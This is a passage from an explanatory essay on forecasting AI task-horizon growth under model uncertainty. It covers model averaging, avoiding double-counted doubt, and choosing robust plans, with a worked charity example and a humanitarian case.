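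Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the listed models is true, so it can put nearly all the weight on a single model. Stacking avoids this assumption, but it still cannot predict anything outside the combinations of its models. Forecasters can reserve some probability for "none of these", but this covers the gap only as well as they can guess its size. Guessing still seems better than setting the reserve to zero, provided nobody mistakes the guess for a measurement.

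The risk of counting the same doubt twice is easier to reduce. Suppose past data support a first doubling time of 5 to 7 months, but Ada widened this to 4 to 8 because she suspected that growth might change pace. She then counts that suspicion again when she adds the superexponential curve and the plateau. With the narrower range and the same weights, her 80% interval would run from 35 to 68 months instead of 31 to 76, so the wider range accounts for about 12 of the interval's 45 months. She can avoid this by basing each parameter's range only on the evidence for that parameter, then adding rival curves, and adjusting by judgement only for what is still missing.

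### Plans without a single distribution

titotal offered no alternative model to AI 2027, because turning beliefs about AI into yearly forecasts would only encourage overconfidence. The advice was to choose plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty and to avoid actions that could end very badly if the forecast is wrong.

Suppose a charity has a fixed budget to prepare for the 1,000-hour milestone. The table gives each plan an invented score out of 10 for how well it would work on each curve. The last column is the largest gap, on any one curve, between the plan's score and the best plan's score.

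| Plan | Superexponential | Exponential | Plateau | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend everything in three years | 10 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| Spend evenly over ten years | 3 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Spend half in three years, then review | 7 | 7 | 6 | 3 |

A charity that wants to keep its largest shortfall small would choose the third plan, and it doesn't need to weight the curves to do so. The third plan is also the best choice under Ben's weights, with an average score of 6.8 against 5.8 for spending everything early. Under Ada's weights, spending everything early scores higher, by about 7.8 to 7. She gains less than a point on average by following her forecast, but would lose five points if growth levelled off.

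This approach still requires the charity to judge which curves to include and how well each plan would work, and one far-fetched curve with terrible consequences could determine the choice. Some decisions also have no middle option. A person choosing whether to start a long degree can't easily do half of it and review, so they need at least a rough probability that the qualification will still be useful.

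Thompson and Smith would start with the decision and ask whether a model is good enough to inform it, since even the best available model may not be. They worked with a group of humanitarian organisations that takes up to 72 hours to release and allocate money after an alert. Heatwave forecasts for Pakistan are reliable several days ahead, so the group can act on them. For hazards where forecasts contain little information, Thompson and Smith would advise the group to decide on social, economic and practical grounds instead.

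In the toy curves, with a first doubling time of 6 months, the horizon after one year is 4.0 hours on the exponential and plateau curves and 4.3 hours on the superexponential, so a company deciding which tasks to give AI next year can use any of them. After five years, the curves range from less than 500 hours to infinity, so a decision that depends on the horizon at that point should not rely on one curve alone.
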